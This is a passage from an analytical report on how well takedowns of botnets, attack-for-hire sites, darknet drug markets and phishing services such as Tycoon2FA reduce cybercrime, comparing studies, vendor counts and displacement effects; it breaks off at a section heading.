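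TrickBot's survival also helped to undo the next big takedown. In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that delivered other criminals' malware. In April, an update the police had sent to infected computers deleted Emotet from them. Emotet stayed quiet for almost ten months after the January takeover. Then, in November, Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point saw computers infected with TrickBot installing Emotet, so its operators could start again with another gang's victims. Dark Reading's *Trickbot Comes Up With a New Set of Tricks* reports that more than 140,000 TrickBot computers were involved.

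In August 2023 the FBI redirected the Qakbot botnet's traffic to its own servers and sent the infected computers a program that removed the malware. It found more than 700,000 infected computers but announced no arrests. Within weeks, criminals were using the same kinds of emails to spread two other malware programs, DarkGate and Pikabot. Qakbot reappeared in small campaigns that December. In 2025 US prosecutors charged its alleged leader. They said that after the takedown his group switched to flooding employees with unwanted emails and then posing as IT staff offering to help.

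The FBI's Qakbot operation was worthwhile for the victims whose computers it cleaned. But Qakbot's customers mainly wanted access to company networks, which other suppliers could also provide.

### Lumma Stealer and Operation Endgame

Lumma Stealer is a program that criminals rent to steal passwords and other data from infected computers. In May 2025, Microsoft and authorities in several countries seized or blocked about 2,300 of its domains. Microsoft had found more than 394,000 infected computers in the previous two months. The security company Trend Micro saw activity drop after the takedown but return to nearly its usual level between June and July.

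Lumma suffered another setback that autumn when somebody published personal details of people allegedly behind it. Activity fell, and customers moved to its rivals Vidar and StealC. By late October, Trend Micro was detecting more Lumma activity again. The exposure seems to have hurt the business about as much as losing 2,300 domains, though neither effect lasted long.

Since 2024, police have tried to disrupt several suppliers at the same time. Operation Endgame, which the European police agency Europol coordinates, targets the malware that gives ransomware gangs and fraudsters access to computers. Its largest announced phases include the following.

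| Phase | Targets | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Pikabot, Bumblebee, TrickBot and others | Over 100 | Over 2,000 |
| May 2025 | Qakbot, Bumblebee, TrickBot and others | About 300 | 650 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 |

Pikabot, which had picked up some of Qakbot's customers, lasted about nine months before police acted against it. Police targeted Bumblebee, TrickBot and StealC twice each. In November 2026, five months after the first StealC seizures, investigators dismantled 102 of its servers (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Either the operators had rebuilt or police had missed those servers in June.

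Repeated action could still make the business less profitable, and removing several competitors at once leaves customers with fewer alternatives. Europol's server counts don't measure either effect.

Endgame also has benefits that don't depend on what the operators do next. Albanian Daily News' *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 investigators recovered 27 million stolen logins and restricted the use of more than €41 million in cryptocurrency. In November they found logins belonging to 6.4 million victims, who can now check whether criminals had their passwords and change them. They also cleaned 681 hacked websites that were spreading Gootloader. The Dutch police announcement, Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026), adds that investigators targeted the main suspects.

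The US Department of Justice attributes about $28.8 million in losses since 2018 to Gootloader, or roughly $3.6 million a year. Keeping it offline for a year would prevent about that much in losses if its customers found no other way into victims' networks, and less if they did. The total may well be incomplete, since the department counted ransomware victims only in the US.

### Whether the method explains the result

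Botnets seem to stay down longer when police remove more than servers.

| Operation | What police or companies removed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Hosting | Spam back to its old volume in about four months |
| TrickBot, 2020 | Servers | New versions within 48 hours |
| Lumma Stealer, 2025 | Domains | Nearly normal activity within about two months |
| Emotet, 2021 | Servers and infections | Return after almost ten months |
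| Qakbot, 2023 | Servers and infections | Small campaigns after less than four months |
| Dyre, 2015 | Servers and people | No return, but TrickBot appeared the next year |

This makes sense in theory, because a network of infected computers takes longer to replace than a domain. But the recoveries aren't comparable, since a new version of TrickBot is a much weaker sign of recovery than a return to full volume. Six famous cases are also a small sample. And police don't choose their methods at random, because they can delete malware only if they have deeply infiltrated a botnet and can arrest people only where the local authorities cooperate. Botnets that are easier to infiltrate may also be easier to keep offline.

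Another problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose many botnets each infect an average of 10,000 new computers a month, but some happen to infect 15,000 one month. If police choose their targets from those, the targets' infections will probably fall by about a third the next month even if the police do nothing.

Botnets can grow and shrink even when no takedown is under way. Upatre had been growing rapidly in the weeks before the Dyre arrests, so it might have declined without them. Dridex shrank from March 2016 for unknown reasons, almost three months after police had stopped redirecting its traffic. If the takedown had happened in March, it would have looked like a great success. Ife and colleagues also warn that botnets that attract a takedown may differ from those that don't.

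Regression to the mean doesn't explain most of the immediate effects. McColo's customers stopped sending spam within hours of it going offline and started again when it came back, which ordinary fluctuation can't explain. Microsoft timed the TrickBot operation around an election, so it was less likely to have caught the botnet at a peak. Emotet's long inactivity is also hard to attribute to chance. Regression to the mean is a more serious problem for claims about gradual declines over several months.

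To measure the effects of a takedown, researchers would need to follow similar botnets that police left alone. Investigators usually have more targets than they can handle, so they could list comparable botnets and choose at random which to hit first. Operation Endgame makes this harder because it hit several suppliers at once, which may limit displacement but also removes some of the botnets that researchers could have used for comparison.

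## Before-and-after studies of attack-for-hire sites and online drug markets

Booter takedowns are easier to evaluate than botnet takedowns. A booter is a website that sells attacks which flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. A month's access typically costs $10 to $20, and most customers want to knock an opponent out of an online game. The attacks leave traces on computers around the world, so researchers can count them whether or not a seized site comes back. Online drug markets also leave good records, because buyers review what they buy.

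Attack-for-hire sites and online drug markets, though not fraud themselves, depend on customers who have to find a seller and trust it, as do services that rent out phishing tools.

### The booter seizures of December 2018

On December 19, 2018, the FBI announced that it had seized 15 booter domains and arrested three operators. This took only seven or eight working booters offline, because some of the domains were duplicates or no longer in use.

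Many booters multiply their traffic by bouncing it off other people's poorly configured servers. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) counted these attacks with honeypots, decoy servers that look useful to an attacker but record the attempt instead of passing it on. They then used an interrupted time series to compare the counts with what earlier trends and seasonal patterns would predict. Attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. The attack totals that booters display on their own websites dropped at the same time, which makes the result more credible.

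In these models, the coefficient for an event is on a logarithmic scale, so a coefficient of *b* means that attacks were exp(*b*) times the expected number. For the 2018 seizures, *b* was −0.393, and exp(−0.393) = 0.675, a fall of about 32%. The follow-up paper, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021), gives 32% in its tables but 39% in its text. The 39% probably comes from reading the coefficient as a percentage.

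Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, studied the same seizures using traffic records from two internet providers and a large exchange where networks connect. They compared traffic in the 30 days before and after the seizures, and in the 40 days before and after. Traffic to the servers misused in attacks fell sharply, in one case to 23% of its earlier level. But neither the traffic from those servers to victims nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly.

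The two studies' data covered different parts of the internet. To avoid counting harmless traffic, Kopp and colleagues counted a system as under attack only if it received more than a gigabit per second from more than ten servers. That rule removed 78% of the possible targets, so they could have missed a fall in smaller attacks. They also didn't adjust for the time of year. Attacks probably fell, but there is no good evidence that victims of the largest attacks noticed the drop.

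One booter quickly returned on a new domain that had been registered in June and left unused. Three days after the seizure, that domain ranked among the world's million most popular websites. Kopp and colleagues had earlier bought attacks from this booter against their own equipment, and their old login still worked. The operator had evidently kept the customer database and lost little besides the old domain.

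The seizures also changed who sold the attacks. Before them, the market had several medium-sized booters. Afterwards, most of the business moved to a single large booter that the FBI hadn't seized, and it came to account for more than 60% of the attacks that booters reported.

### Arrests, sentences and a forum ban

The 2021 follow-up compares 13 events between 2016 and 2018. Five periods of unusually few attacks coincided with one or more of them.

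| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Seizure of the booter Webstresser and four arrests, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, autumn 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| Seizure of 15 domains and three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

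The longest fall in attacks followed a forum ban rather than a seizure. Booters, or attack-for-hire sites, advertised on HackForums, where customers also compared them. The forum's owner closed its booter section after a phone call from an FBI agent. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it closed in 2018, and later attempts failed. Booters ended up with their own small chat channels, which made them harder for new customers to find.

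Three campaigns that relied on arrests alone, 38 in total, had no measurable effect. Booter operators told the researchers they assumed that anyone who got caught had made a mistake they themselves would avoid. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks after the Webstresser operation, in which Dutch police took part. Collier and colleagues suspect retaliation.

These figures need some caution because the researchers first looked for periods when attacks fell below the prediction and then matched them to police action. With 13 events in about two and a half years, a random dip would often be close to one. The 40% fall after the Mirai sentencing is the largest in the table, although the sentences were lenient and nobody in the booter chat channels seemed to discuss sentencing. The researchers think other disruptions, such as large booters closing temporarily, explain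 some of the falls around that time.

### Police adverts for people looking for a booter

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that appeared when young people in Britain searched for booters. The adverts warned that booter attacks are illegal.

Attacks on British targets had been rising since 2016. During the campaign the trend became almost flat, with its slope falling from 2.9 to 0.1, while attacks on American targets kept rising. The researchers used the victim's country as a stand-in for the attacker's because online games usually match players with others in the same country. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, far less than any of the seizures, though it may not have caused the change.

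Collier and colleagues suggest that the adverts mainly stopped newcomers. Most booter customers are young and buy only a few attacks before losing interest, so the market needs a steady supply of new customers. Someone who gives up at the first search has no supplier or habit yet, so they are less likely to move to another site.

The evidence comes from one country and one period, though. The campaign began the week a British court sentenced a 19-year-old over vDOS, and the Webstresser seizure came in the middle of it. The apparent effect also disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. *Assessing the Aftermath* reports mixed short-term results from similar adverts that police in other European countries tried later.

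### Two waves of seizures in 2022 and 2023

On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. Police arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. A second wave followed on May 5, 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* evaluates the operation, which some of its own researchers had worked on. They had helped police choose the targets and hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites, which gave them unusually good data.

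| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains seized | 49 | 13 |
| Booters affected | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |

The second wave looks like a failure partly because nine of its 11 targets had already come back after the first. Most operators who were willing to give up had done so before the second wave. The nine also seem to have learned from experience, as their median time from registering a domain to reopening was only one hour.

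Operators found it easier to bring their sites back than to regain customers. Before the first wave of takedowns, the seized domains had 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, according to estimates from the web-traffic company Similarweb. Traffic to their replacements settled at about 5,000 visits a day within two weeks. *Assessing the Aftermath* puts the loss of traffic at 80% to 90%, even though most of the new addresses differed from the old ones only in their ending. After the second wave, the newest replacements had hardly any visitors.

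The Similarweb figures are estimates, but they correlated fairly well (0.81) with the researchers' own logs from the warning page. The fall in visits is too large to be measurement error. Judged by visits alone, the operation would look like a great success.

### What four sets of attack data showed

The researchers also counted attacks over two years, using four sources that could each have missed something the others caught.

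- Hopscotch, a worldwide set of honeypots run from Cambridge, recorded attempts to bounce traffic off servers.
- AmpPot, a separate set of honeypots in nine countries, recorded the same kind of attack.
- NETSCOUT, a network-security company, supplied alerts from its customers. These also covered attacks that don't use bounced traffic, but many booter attacks are too small or short to trigger an alert.
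- The booters' own websites displayed running totals, which the researchers collected every Monday from 207 booters.

For the first wave, the Hopscotch coefficient was −0.4991, and exp(−0.4991) = 0.61, so attacks were 39% below the number expected. The table converts the other coefficients the same way. It separates NETSCOUT's alerts by internet protocol because booters mostly bounce traffic using UDP. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

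| Source | First wave, December 2022 | Second wave, May 2023 | Christmas 2021, no takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | −39%* | +27% | −37%* |
| AmpPot | −43%* | −33% | +24% |
| NETSCOUT, UDP | −16%* | +3% | −18%* |
| NETSCOUT, TCP | −1% | +3% | −20%* |
| Booters' own totals | −13%* | 0% | −9% |

All four sources show a fall after the first wave, but their estimates of its size differ. The honeypot estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Hopscotch runs from a 3% fall to a 62% fall, compared with 5% to 20% for the booters' own totals. A fall of about 15% would fit all four sources. But the sources don't count the same things. Booters claimed about 55 million attacks a week before the first wave, over a thousand times as many as Hopscotch recorded.

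The fall lasted six weeks at most. By February 2023 the Hopscotch count was back to its earlier level, and it then went higher.

None of the changes after the second wave was statistically significant. The honeypot estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large change, as the Hopscotch interval runs from a 27% fall to a 121% rise. The booters' own totals are more informative, and a change of more than about 9% in either direction is unlikely based on them.

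### Whether Christmas explains the fall

Police often act against booters just before Christmas because they expect more attacks during the school holidays. The effect is hard to measure because the number of attacks changes over Christmas anyway.

According to Hopscotch, attacks fell by almost as much at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, as they did a year later, when the sites were seized. NETSCOUT's UDP figures show a slightly larger fall in 2021 than in 2022. From these two sources alone, you could reasonably conclude that the seizures achieved nothing.

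AmpPot shows the opposite pattern, with 24% more attacks than expected at Christmas 2021 and 43% fewer after the seizures. It is odd that two honeypot systems built to detect the same kind of attack differ so much for 2021, which is a reason not to rely on either alone. The booters' totals fell in both years, by 9% and then 13%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

A statistical model can't fully separate the effect of Christmas from that of the takedown because the data cover only two Christmases, so *Assessing the Aftermath* treats the measured fall as an upper bound on the combined effect of the takedown and everything else that happened that month. The seizures probably caused part of the fall, since all four sources moved in the same direction only in the year of the takedown, but it is unclear how much. A seizure in a quieter month with no school holidays would be easier to evaluate,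 but it wouldn't protect people when police expect the most attacks.

### Why attacks recovered when the old brands didn't

The seized booters (attack-for-hire sites) permanently lost most of their visitors, but the number of attacks returned to normal within weeks. This may be mainly because police missed much of the market. Two large booters, which together accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves of takedowns.

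Those two, though, kept growing at about their earlier rate rather than absorbing the seized sites' business, as the large surviving site had in 2018. The recovery came from many small new booters, none of which gained much of the market. Beginners can set up a booter cheaply because they can use ready-made website code and rent attack capacity from a larger service. One operator told Collier and colleagues that 70% of his capacity came from other sites.

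Customers also had alternatives. A quarter of the roughly 650,000 internet addresses that visited the warning page had tried more than one seized booter. One customer's software kept sending attack requests to a seized booter months after police had closed it, apparently without anyone noticing. The researchers think this customer was probably a reseller. Resellers can change supplier without their own customers learning a new name, so a count of visits to booter websites misses some of the trade.

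The 23 booters that never returned are the best evidence that the seizures reduced supply. Two operators announced that they were leaving, and one wrote the day after the seizures that the income had become too risky. Others left without explanation. But small booters rarely last long, and several had closed voluntarily in the weeks before the first wave. Some of the 23 would have disappeared anyway, and *Assessing the Aftermath* gives no closure rate for the booters that police left alone.

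Some operators who seemed to quit may have started again under new names. The researchers identified returning booters from announcements in the booters' own Telegram channels. They would have counted an operator who abandoned the old brand and its customers as gone, and treated the new site as a newcomer.

### Decoy sites and damage to trust

The NCA tried to make customers distrust whatever replaced the seized booters. Before the first wave, it set up fake booters that looked real and accepted registrations. The fake sites later displayed warnings, and officers visited a few of the people who had signed up.

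The fake sites had 7,001 visits in two months, fewer than the real booters had been getting in a single day. Visits peaked on December 30 and mostly stopped about a week later. If the fake sites had a wider effect, it came through rumour. In March 2023 the NCA revealed that it had been running them, and HackForums users began warning each other about police traps. Posters also seemed more afraid of arrest than five years earlier, when many had dismissed the British police as incompetent. The researchers note that there were few such posts.

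Other signs also suggest that takedowns damage trust between criminals. Webstresser's customers lost the money in their accounts and had to find a new seller without knowing whether it was honest. After the 2018 seizures, some server managers quit. Their booters could no longer deliver attacks, and customers accused the booters of running a scam. In 2022, returning booters tried to keep customers' goodwill by adding free days to their subscriptions. Even so, weekly messages in the seized booters' chat channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 over two months.

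It is hard to tell how much of the lost traffic was due to mistrust. Customers who never learned the new address would also have stopped visiting, and a popular directory of booters closed soon after the first wave. The replacements may have failed mainly because people couldn't find them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how many people saw the new address but chose not to use it.

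### Booter operations since 2024

The seizures continued under the name Operation PowerOFF. In December 2024, police closed 27 booters and arrested three operators. An action week in April 2026 involved 21 countries, took down 53 domains and led to four arrests, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF*. Police also warned more than 75,000 people they had identified as customers, shifting the emphasis from sellers to buyers.

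In September 2026 the US Department of Justice seized NightmareStresser, which claimed to be the longest-running attack-for-hire site. It had already lost a domain in the 2022 seizures (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*), so one of the original targets, with a reported 550,000 users, was still operating almost four years later.

Nobody seems to have published a study of these later operations comparable to the studies of the earlier ones. Police could have tested whether the warnings worked by sending them to a random half of the 75,000 customers in April and to the rest a few months later, and comparing how many in each group bought another attack before the second batch went out.

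### Drug markets after Silk Road

Silk Road, which opened in 2011, was the first large online drug market to combine anonymity software with customer reviews. The FBI closed it in October 2013, and Silk Road 2 opened the following month. Ladegaard (2019), in *Crime displacement in digital drug markets*, estimated sales from the reviews, which buyers had to leave after each purchase. By autumn 2014, sales on Silk Road 2 were about $6.6 million a month, almost as much as on the original at its height.

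At least 84 of Silk Road 2's 573 active sellers at that time had worked on the original site. The true number could be higher, because Ladegaard matched sellers mostly by username and would have missed anyone who changed theirs. It is therefore unclear how much of the new market came from displaced sellers and how much from newcomers, who may have heard about online drug sales through news of the seizure.

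In November 2014, police in 17 countries closed Silk Road 2 and several other markets in Operation Onymous. Ladegaard counted 19 open markets before the operation and 12 after it. The number recovered in about six months and reached 25 by March 2016. Europol had announced the closure of more than 50 markets, a figure that would have overstated how much the choice of markets had narrowed.

Researchers disagree about how many sellers moved. Ladegaard found that of 672 sellers active on Silk Road 2 just before it closed, 357 later sold on Agora and 298 on Evolution, the two largest remaining markets. Some used both, but at least 53% of the 672 kept selling on one or the other. These sellers together earned about $5.6 million a month on the two sites. In a 2017 study, David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni estimated that only 8% of sellers from the closed markets had registered on new ones by 12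 weeks after the operation.

Ladegaard suggests that the gap may come from the choice of markets and from irregular data in the earlier study. The two studies may also have measured different things. Many drug sellers work on several markets at once. A seller who already had a shop on Agora didn't need to register there after losing Silk Road 2, so a count of new registrations would miss them. Ladegaard's count would include them even if their Agora sales hadn't changed. Measuring displacement requires knowing how much each seller's business elsewhere grew after the closure, and Ladegaard had too little data from before the closure to work that out.

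Ladegaard also studied a case in which police removed one seller and left the market open. In December 2014, Dutch police arrested the man behind HollandOnline, who sold about $11,800 worth of MDMA a week on Agora. The other established Dutch sellers' combined revenue then rose by about $7,000 a week, roughly 60% of what HollandOnline had been earning. Police kept the arrest secret for three months, so fear of the police is unlikely to explain the change.

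This is perpetrator displacement, the form that the reviews of street crime left out. Ladegaard concludes that the arrest moderately reduced the Dutch MDMA trade, but the evidence for a net fall is weak. The main statistical model estimates a fall of only about 2%, with a margin of error of roughly 20% either way. Individual sellers' revenue also varied so much that some of the $7,000 may have been unrelated to the arrest.

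### AlphaBay, Hansa and police control

In 2017 police took advantage of displacement between markets. Dutch officers secretly took control of Hansa, one of the largest drug markets, in June and kept it running for almost a month. When American authorities closed its bigger rival AlphaBay, many buyers and sellers moved to Hansa. Police collected information on those who hadn't properly encrypted their messages, and then closed Hansa as well.

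The number of open markets fell from 26 to 17 and was still 17 almost 11 months later. The number of single-seller shops fell from 20 to 16 and then to 10. After Operation Onymous, the number of markets recovered in about half that time. The difference fits the idea that people become more cautious once they know the police may be running the market they flee to. But this compares only two operations, and the number of markets doesn't measure how much they sell. A few large markets could have taken over the trade of many small ones.

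The Dutch police also allowed crime to continue while they ran Hansa. They banned fentanyl, an extremely potent opioid, but let other drug sales go on because they believed these would otherwise have happened on another market. This assumption about displacement is harder to defend if many of the sellers would instead have stopped selling.

Users' forum posts suggest that most intend to carry on. Décary-Hétu, Faubert and colleagues (2023), in *Like aspirin for arthritis*, analysed posts about two later police operations. Users described only minor deterrence, which depended on circumstances, and in most cases said they would change sites or methods. These posts probably understate deterrence, because people scared away from drug markets have little reason to keep posting about them. They also record intentions, which may not match what people did.

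### Applying these results to fraud

People who buy drugs or attacks look for a seller and may give up if the search is too difficult. In fraud, the fraudster contacts the victim, and the victim of a fake bank page has usually never heard of the service that made it. Damage to a seized service's reputation therefore doesn't deter victims.

A takedown could still deter people who rent fraud tools, since they have to trust a reopened service just as a booter's customers do. The booter results suggest that a seized service may reopen within days and still lose most of its business, while rivals and new services gain what it lost.

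Phishers are probably more determined than most booter customers, though, because they lose an income if they stop, while a teenager who wants to win a game can find something else to do. Drug sellers are a closer comparison in this respect, and at least half of those on Silk Road 2 continued selling elsewhere. Warning adverts might discourage a beginner searching for a phishing kit, but they are unlikely to deter the manager of a scam centre.

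Police would also find it harder to run a phishing service than a drug market, because anyone who entered a password on a police-run phishing page would be a victim, whereas Hansa's buyers had chosen to buy drugs. Police would have to intercept the stolen details before customers could use them, without making those customers suspicious. A decoy that takes registrations but never delivers a working tool avoids this problem and is closer to what the NCA did.

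Fraud also lacks an equivalent of the honeypots, which recorded attacks regardless of which booter had sold them. That let researchers see that the total number of attacks recovered even though the seized brands didn't. A study that follows only one phishing service's domains and customers could find the same 80% to 90% fall even if just as many people were still losing money.

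## Observed effects of the 2025 and 2026 takedowns of phishing services

Nobody keeps a neutral worldwide count of phishing attacks. The closest substitute is the records of security companies, which mainly cover attacks on their own customers. Four of these companies counted attacks by the phishing service Tycoon2FA before and after Microsoft and police in several countries seized its domains in March 2026. One found that attacks soon returned to their earlier level, while another measured a fall of more than 90% by June.

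Police or companies acted against four phishing services between September 2025 and September 2026: Tycoon2FA, RaccoonO365, Outsider and EvilTokens. AI was central to EvilTokens but played only a small part in Tycoon2FA.

### RaccoonO365 and the rise of its rival

RaccoonO365 rented out kits for stealing Microsoft 365 logins. In September 2025, Microsoft used a US court order to seize 338 of the service's websites (Microsoft, 2025). Customers had stolen at least 5,000 logins with the kits since July 2024. The operators ran a Telegram group with more than 850 members. They had received at least $100,000 in cryptocurrency, which Microsoft estimated represented 100 to 200 subscriptions, though it said the true number was probably higher.

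Shortly before the seizure, the group began advertising an AI product called AI-MailCheck. Microsoft described it as a way to run larger and more effective attacks but didn't report how many customers had used it. Because the product was new, customers probably stole most of the 5,000 logins without it.

Microsoft identified an alleged leader in Nigeria and referred the case to police. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026) reports that police had arrested the service's developer by March 2026. The figures for stolen logins and subscriptions all come from before the seizure, so they can't measure how many attacks it prevented. Microsoft expected the operators to try to rebuild and planned to use the same lawsuit against any new sites.

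Microsoft also thinks Tycoon2FA probably became popular because of the action against RaccoonO365 and an earlier service, Caffeine. If so, Microsoft's own operations pushed customers towards a stronger competitor. The suggestion is more believable because Microsoft has little reason to invent such a side effect.

The RaccoonO365 seizure is unlikely to explain much of Tycoon2FA's dominance. Barracuda's *A million phishing-as-a-service attacks in two months* (2025) found that Tycoon2FA already accounted for 89% of phishing-kit incidents in January 2025, eight months before the seizure. RaccoonO365 was also much smaller. Its customers stole about 350 logins a month, while Tycoon2FA had about 96,000 victims between August 2023 and March 2026, or roughly 3,100 a month. If every RaccoonO365 customer had switched to Tycoon2FA and kept stealing logins at the same rate, Tycoon2FA would have grown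 by about a tenth.

Caffeine is a better candidate. Microsoft lists it among the services it targeted in the 18 months before March 2026, so some of Caffeine's customers could have moved to Tycoon2FA by January 2025. But Microsoft doesn't say how many, if any, did.

Microsoft calls this movement a "substitution pattern" and argues that repeated takedowns stop any one service from staying dominant and make cybercrime more expensive. Tycoon2FA does not fit the claim about dominance well, because by mid-2025, after action against at least one of its competitors, it accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked.

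### The Tycoon2FA seizure

Tycoon2FA supplied customers with fake login pages that passed whatever the victim typed to the real service. When the victim completed the login, including any second step such as a code from a phone, Tycoon2FA kept the session cookie, a small file that keeps a browser logged in. The customer could then use the account without logging in. Prices started at $120 for ten days or $350 for a month. Customers had to send the phishing emails themselves, often through other criminal services.

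AI had a minor role in Tycoon2FA, whose relay for capturing logins is ordinary software. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that the operators typically used generative AI to make harmless-looking decoy pages for visitors who failed a location check.

On March 4, 2026, Microsoft and Europol announced the seizure of 330 Tycoon2FA domains, including control panels and fake login pages. Police in six European countries seized infrastructure, and Cloudflare removed the parts of the service that ran on its network. Microsoft named an alleged developer, believed to be in Pakistan, but CrowdStrike knew of no action against individuals.

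The login pages were probably the least valuable part of the seizure, since Tycoon2FA usually abandoned each page's address after one to three days. The control panels were harder to do without, because customers ran their campaigns through them. Losing Cloudflare also mattered, since most of the pages had been hosted there and its services made them harder to scan and remove.

### Four counts of one takedown

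The companies measured different things over different periods.

| Company | What it counted | Before the seizure | After the seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Tycoon2FA activity and account break-ins among its customers | Level of early 2026 | 25% of that level on March 4 and 5, then back to normal |
| Okta | Attempts against Microsoft customers who log in through Okta | 885 in the month before | 1,470 in the rest of March, 631 in April |
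| Barracuda | Attacks it detected | About 9 million a month | About 2 million a month |
| Microsoft | Phishing messages linked to Tycoon2FA | 15.1 million a month in late 2025, 8.9 million in February | 1.2 million in June, about 21,000 in July |

CrowdStrike's responders dealt with at least 30 suspected Tycoon2FA incidents between March 4 and March 6. Some of the domains involved had been active since 2025, so the takedown had apparently missed them. CrowdStrike also saw the service log in to stolen accounts from new internet addresses and concluded that the operators had probably acquired them after the takedown. But it first saw at least five of these addresses on March 1 or 2, before the takedown was announced. Those five are weak evidence that the operators were rebuilding, unless the takedown began a few days before the announcement.

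Okta's count of attempts unexpectedly rose by about two-thirds in the weeks after the seizure. By April, it was 29% below its level in the month before the seizure. Because Okta made only a few hundred detections a month, one large campaign could account for much of this movement. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) also reports that within two days of the seizure, Tycoon2FA was using four new network operators, having previously relied mostly on three.

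### Movement to other kits

Barracuda also tracked three of Tycoon2FA's competitors, Mamba 2FA, EvilProxy and Sneaky 2FA. Total attacks using the four kits rose from roughly 20 million to more than 23 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Tycoon 2FA Loses Phishing Kit Crown Amid Surge in Attacks*.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycoon2FA | 9 million | 2 million | −7 million |
| The three competitors | 11 million | 21 million | +10 million |
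| All four | 20 million | 23 million | +3 million |

Tycoon2FA's competitors gained 10 attacks for every 7 that Tycoon2FA lost, a gross ratio of about 1.4. If this ratio were treated as a weighted displacement quotient, it would be −1.4, as if the seizure had made things worse.

Barracuda's figures have no control, so they can't show that the seizure caused the competitors' growth. The competitors may have been growing anyway. In January 2025, Tycoon2FA accounted for 89% of the phishing-kit incidents that Barracuda saw. Just before the seizure, it accounted for 9 million of the four kits' 20 million attacks, or 45%. The two percentages may not cover exactly the same kits, but Tycoon2FA's share had clearly fallen a lot before anyone seized its domains.

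If competitors would have grown to 17 million attacks without the seizure and Tycoon2FA would have shrunk to 7 million, the seizure removed 5 million Tycoon2FA attacks and added 4 million elsewhere. The ratio of added to removed attacks would then be 0.8, a small net benefit. If the competitors would have reached 21 million anyway, the ratio would be zero. Barracuda's totals are consistent with both possibilities.

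The figures do show that competitors had the capacity to take on Tycoon2FA's customers. Barracuda's *Tycoon 2FA didn’t die* reports that rival kits adopted some of Tycoon2FA's tools and that independent users kept running copied or modified versions of its code. An attack that uses Tycoon2FA code inside another kit could be counted under either name, which makes the counts less certain.

Microsoft's own data also show signs that phishing moved to other services. Many phishing pages sit behind a CAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from software. Messages leading to such pages rose from about 5.3 million in February to 11.9 million in March, the month of the seizure. Tycoon2FA hosted 41% of the CAPTCHA pages in March. If it also accounted for 41% of the messages, about 7 million messages led to pages on other services, more than February's total for all services.

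One campaign on March 17 suggests that customers can switch phishing services with little effort. Its senders emailed more than 179,000 organisations, and the links led mostly to Tycoon2FA pages, but also to pages run by EvilTokens and by Sneaky 2FA under its new name, Kratos. Microsoft thinks the messages all came from the same sending tool or service. When one kit goes offline, customers who already use several can send more of their traffic to the others instead of finding a new supplier.

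Microsoft nevertheless concluded in its report on the second quarter of 2026 that no single service had replaced Tycoon2FA at a similar scale. Microsoft and Barracuda could both be right, because three competitors that each gain about 3 million attacks a month can make up for the loss of one large service without any of them becoming as dominant.

### Why the counts disagree

CrowdStrike's and Microsoft's findings differ partly because Microsoft tracked the service for longer. CrowdStrike reported that the service was still working in the first weeks after the seizure. Microsoft's early data were broadly consistent with that, showing a fall of only 15% for March, and it recorded a larger fall only later.

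The two companies disagree about what happened to the people who received those messages. Microsoft found that they were much less likely to reach a working phishing page, while CrowdStrike saw no material decline in successful break-ins. Break-ins are closer to harm, but CrowdStrike sees relatively few of them. Microsoft screens an average of 5.2 billion emails a day (Microsoft, 2026), so its data cover far more people, but they miss attacks it can't see, such as messages to people who use another email provider.

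The size of the decline also depends on the baseline. Microsoft's headline figure is a 92% decline, from a monthly average of 15.1 million messages in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million in June. But volume had already fallen to 8.9 million by February, so about 45% of the decline came before the seizure. Measured from February, the decline to June was 87%.

Okta's data show this more clearly. The company detected 11,199 Tycoon2FA attempts in July 2025 and 885 in the month before the March seizure. That is also a fall of 92%, and all of it happened before the operation.

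Microsoft offers two possible reasons for the 54% fall in messages in January: the usual lull after the holidays and its operation that month against RedVDS. Many Tycoon2FA customers sent their emails from cheap virtual computers rented from RedVDS. If the operation was the cause, taking down one supplier reduced the use of another, which would be a diffusion of benefits. But messages rose by 44% in February, so any such effect may have been brief.

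Each company also has an interest in how people read its figures. Microsoft led the operation. CrowdStrike sells a competing security service and concluded that customers need continuous monitoring. Barracuda advised security teams not to depend on recognising individual kits, and Okta recommended phishing-resistant login methods, including one it sells. These interests probably affect which comparison each company headlines more than they affect the counts.

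### The sudden fall in May

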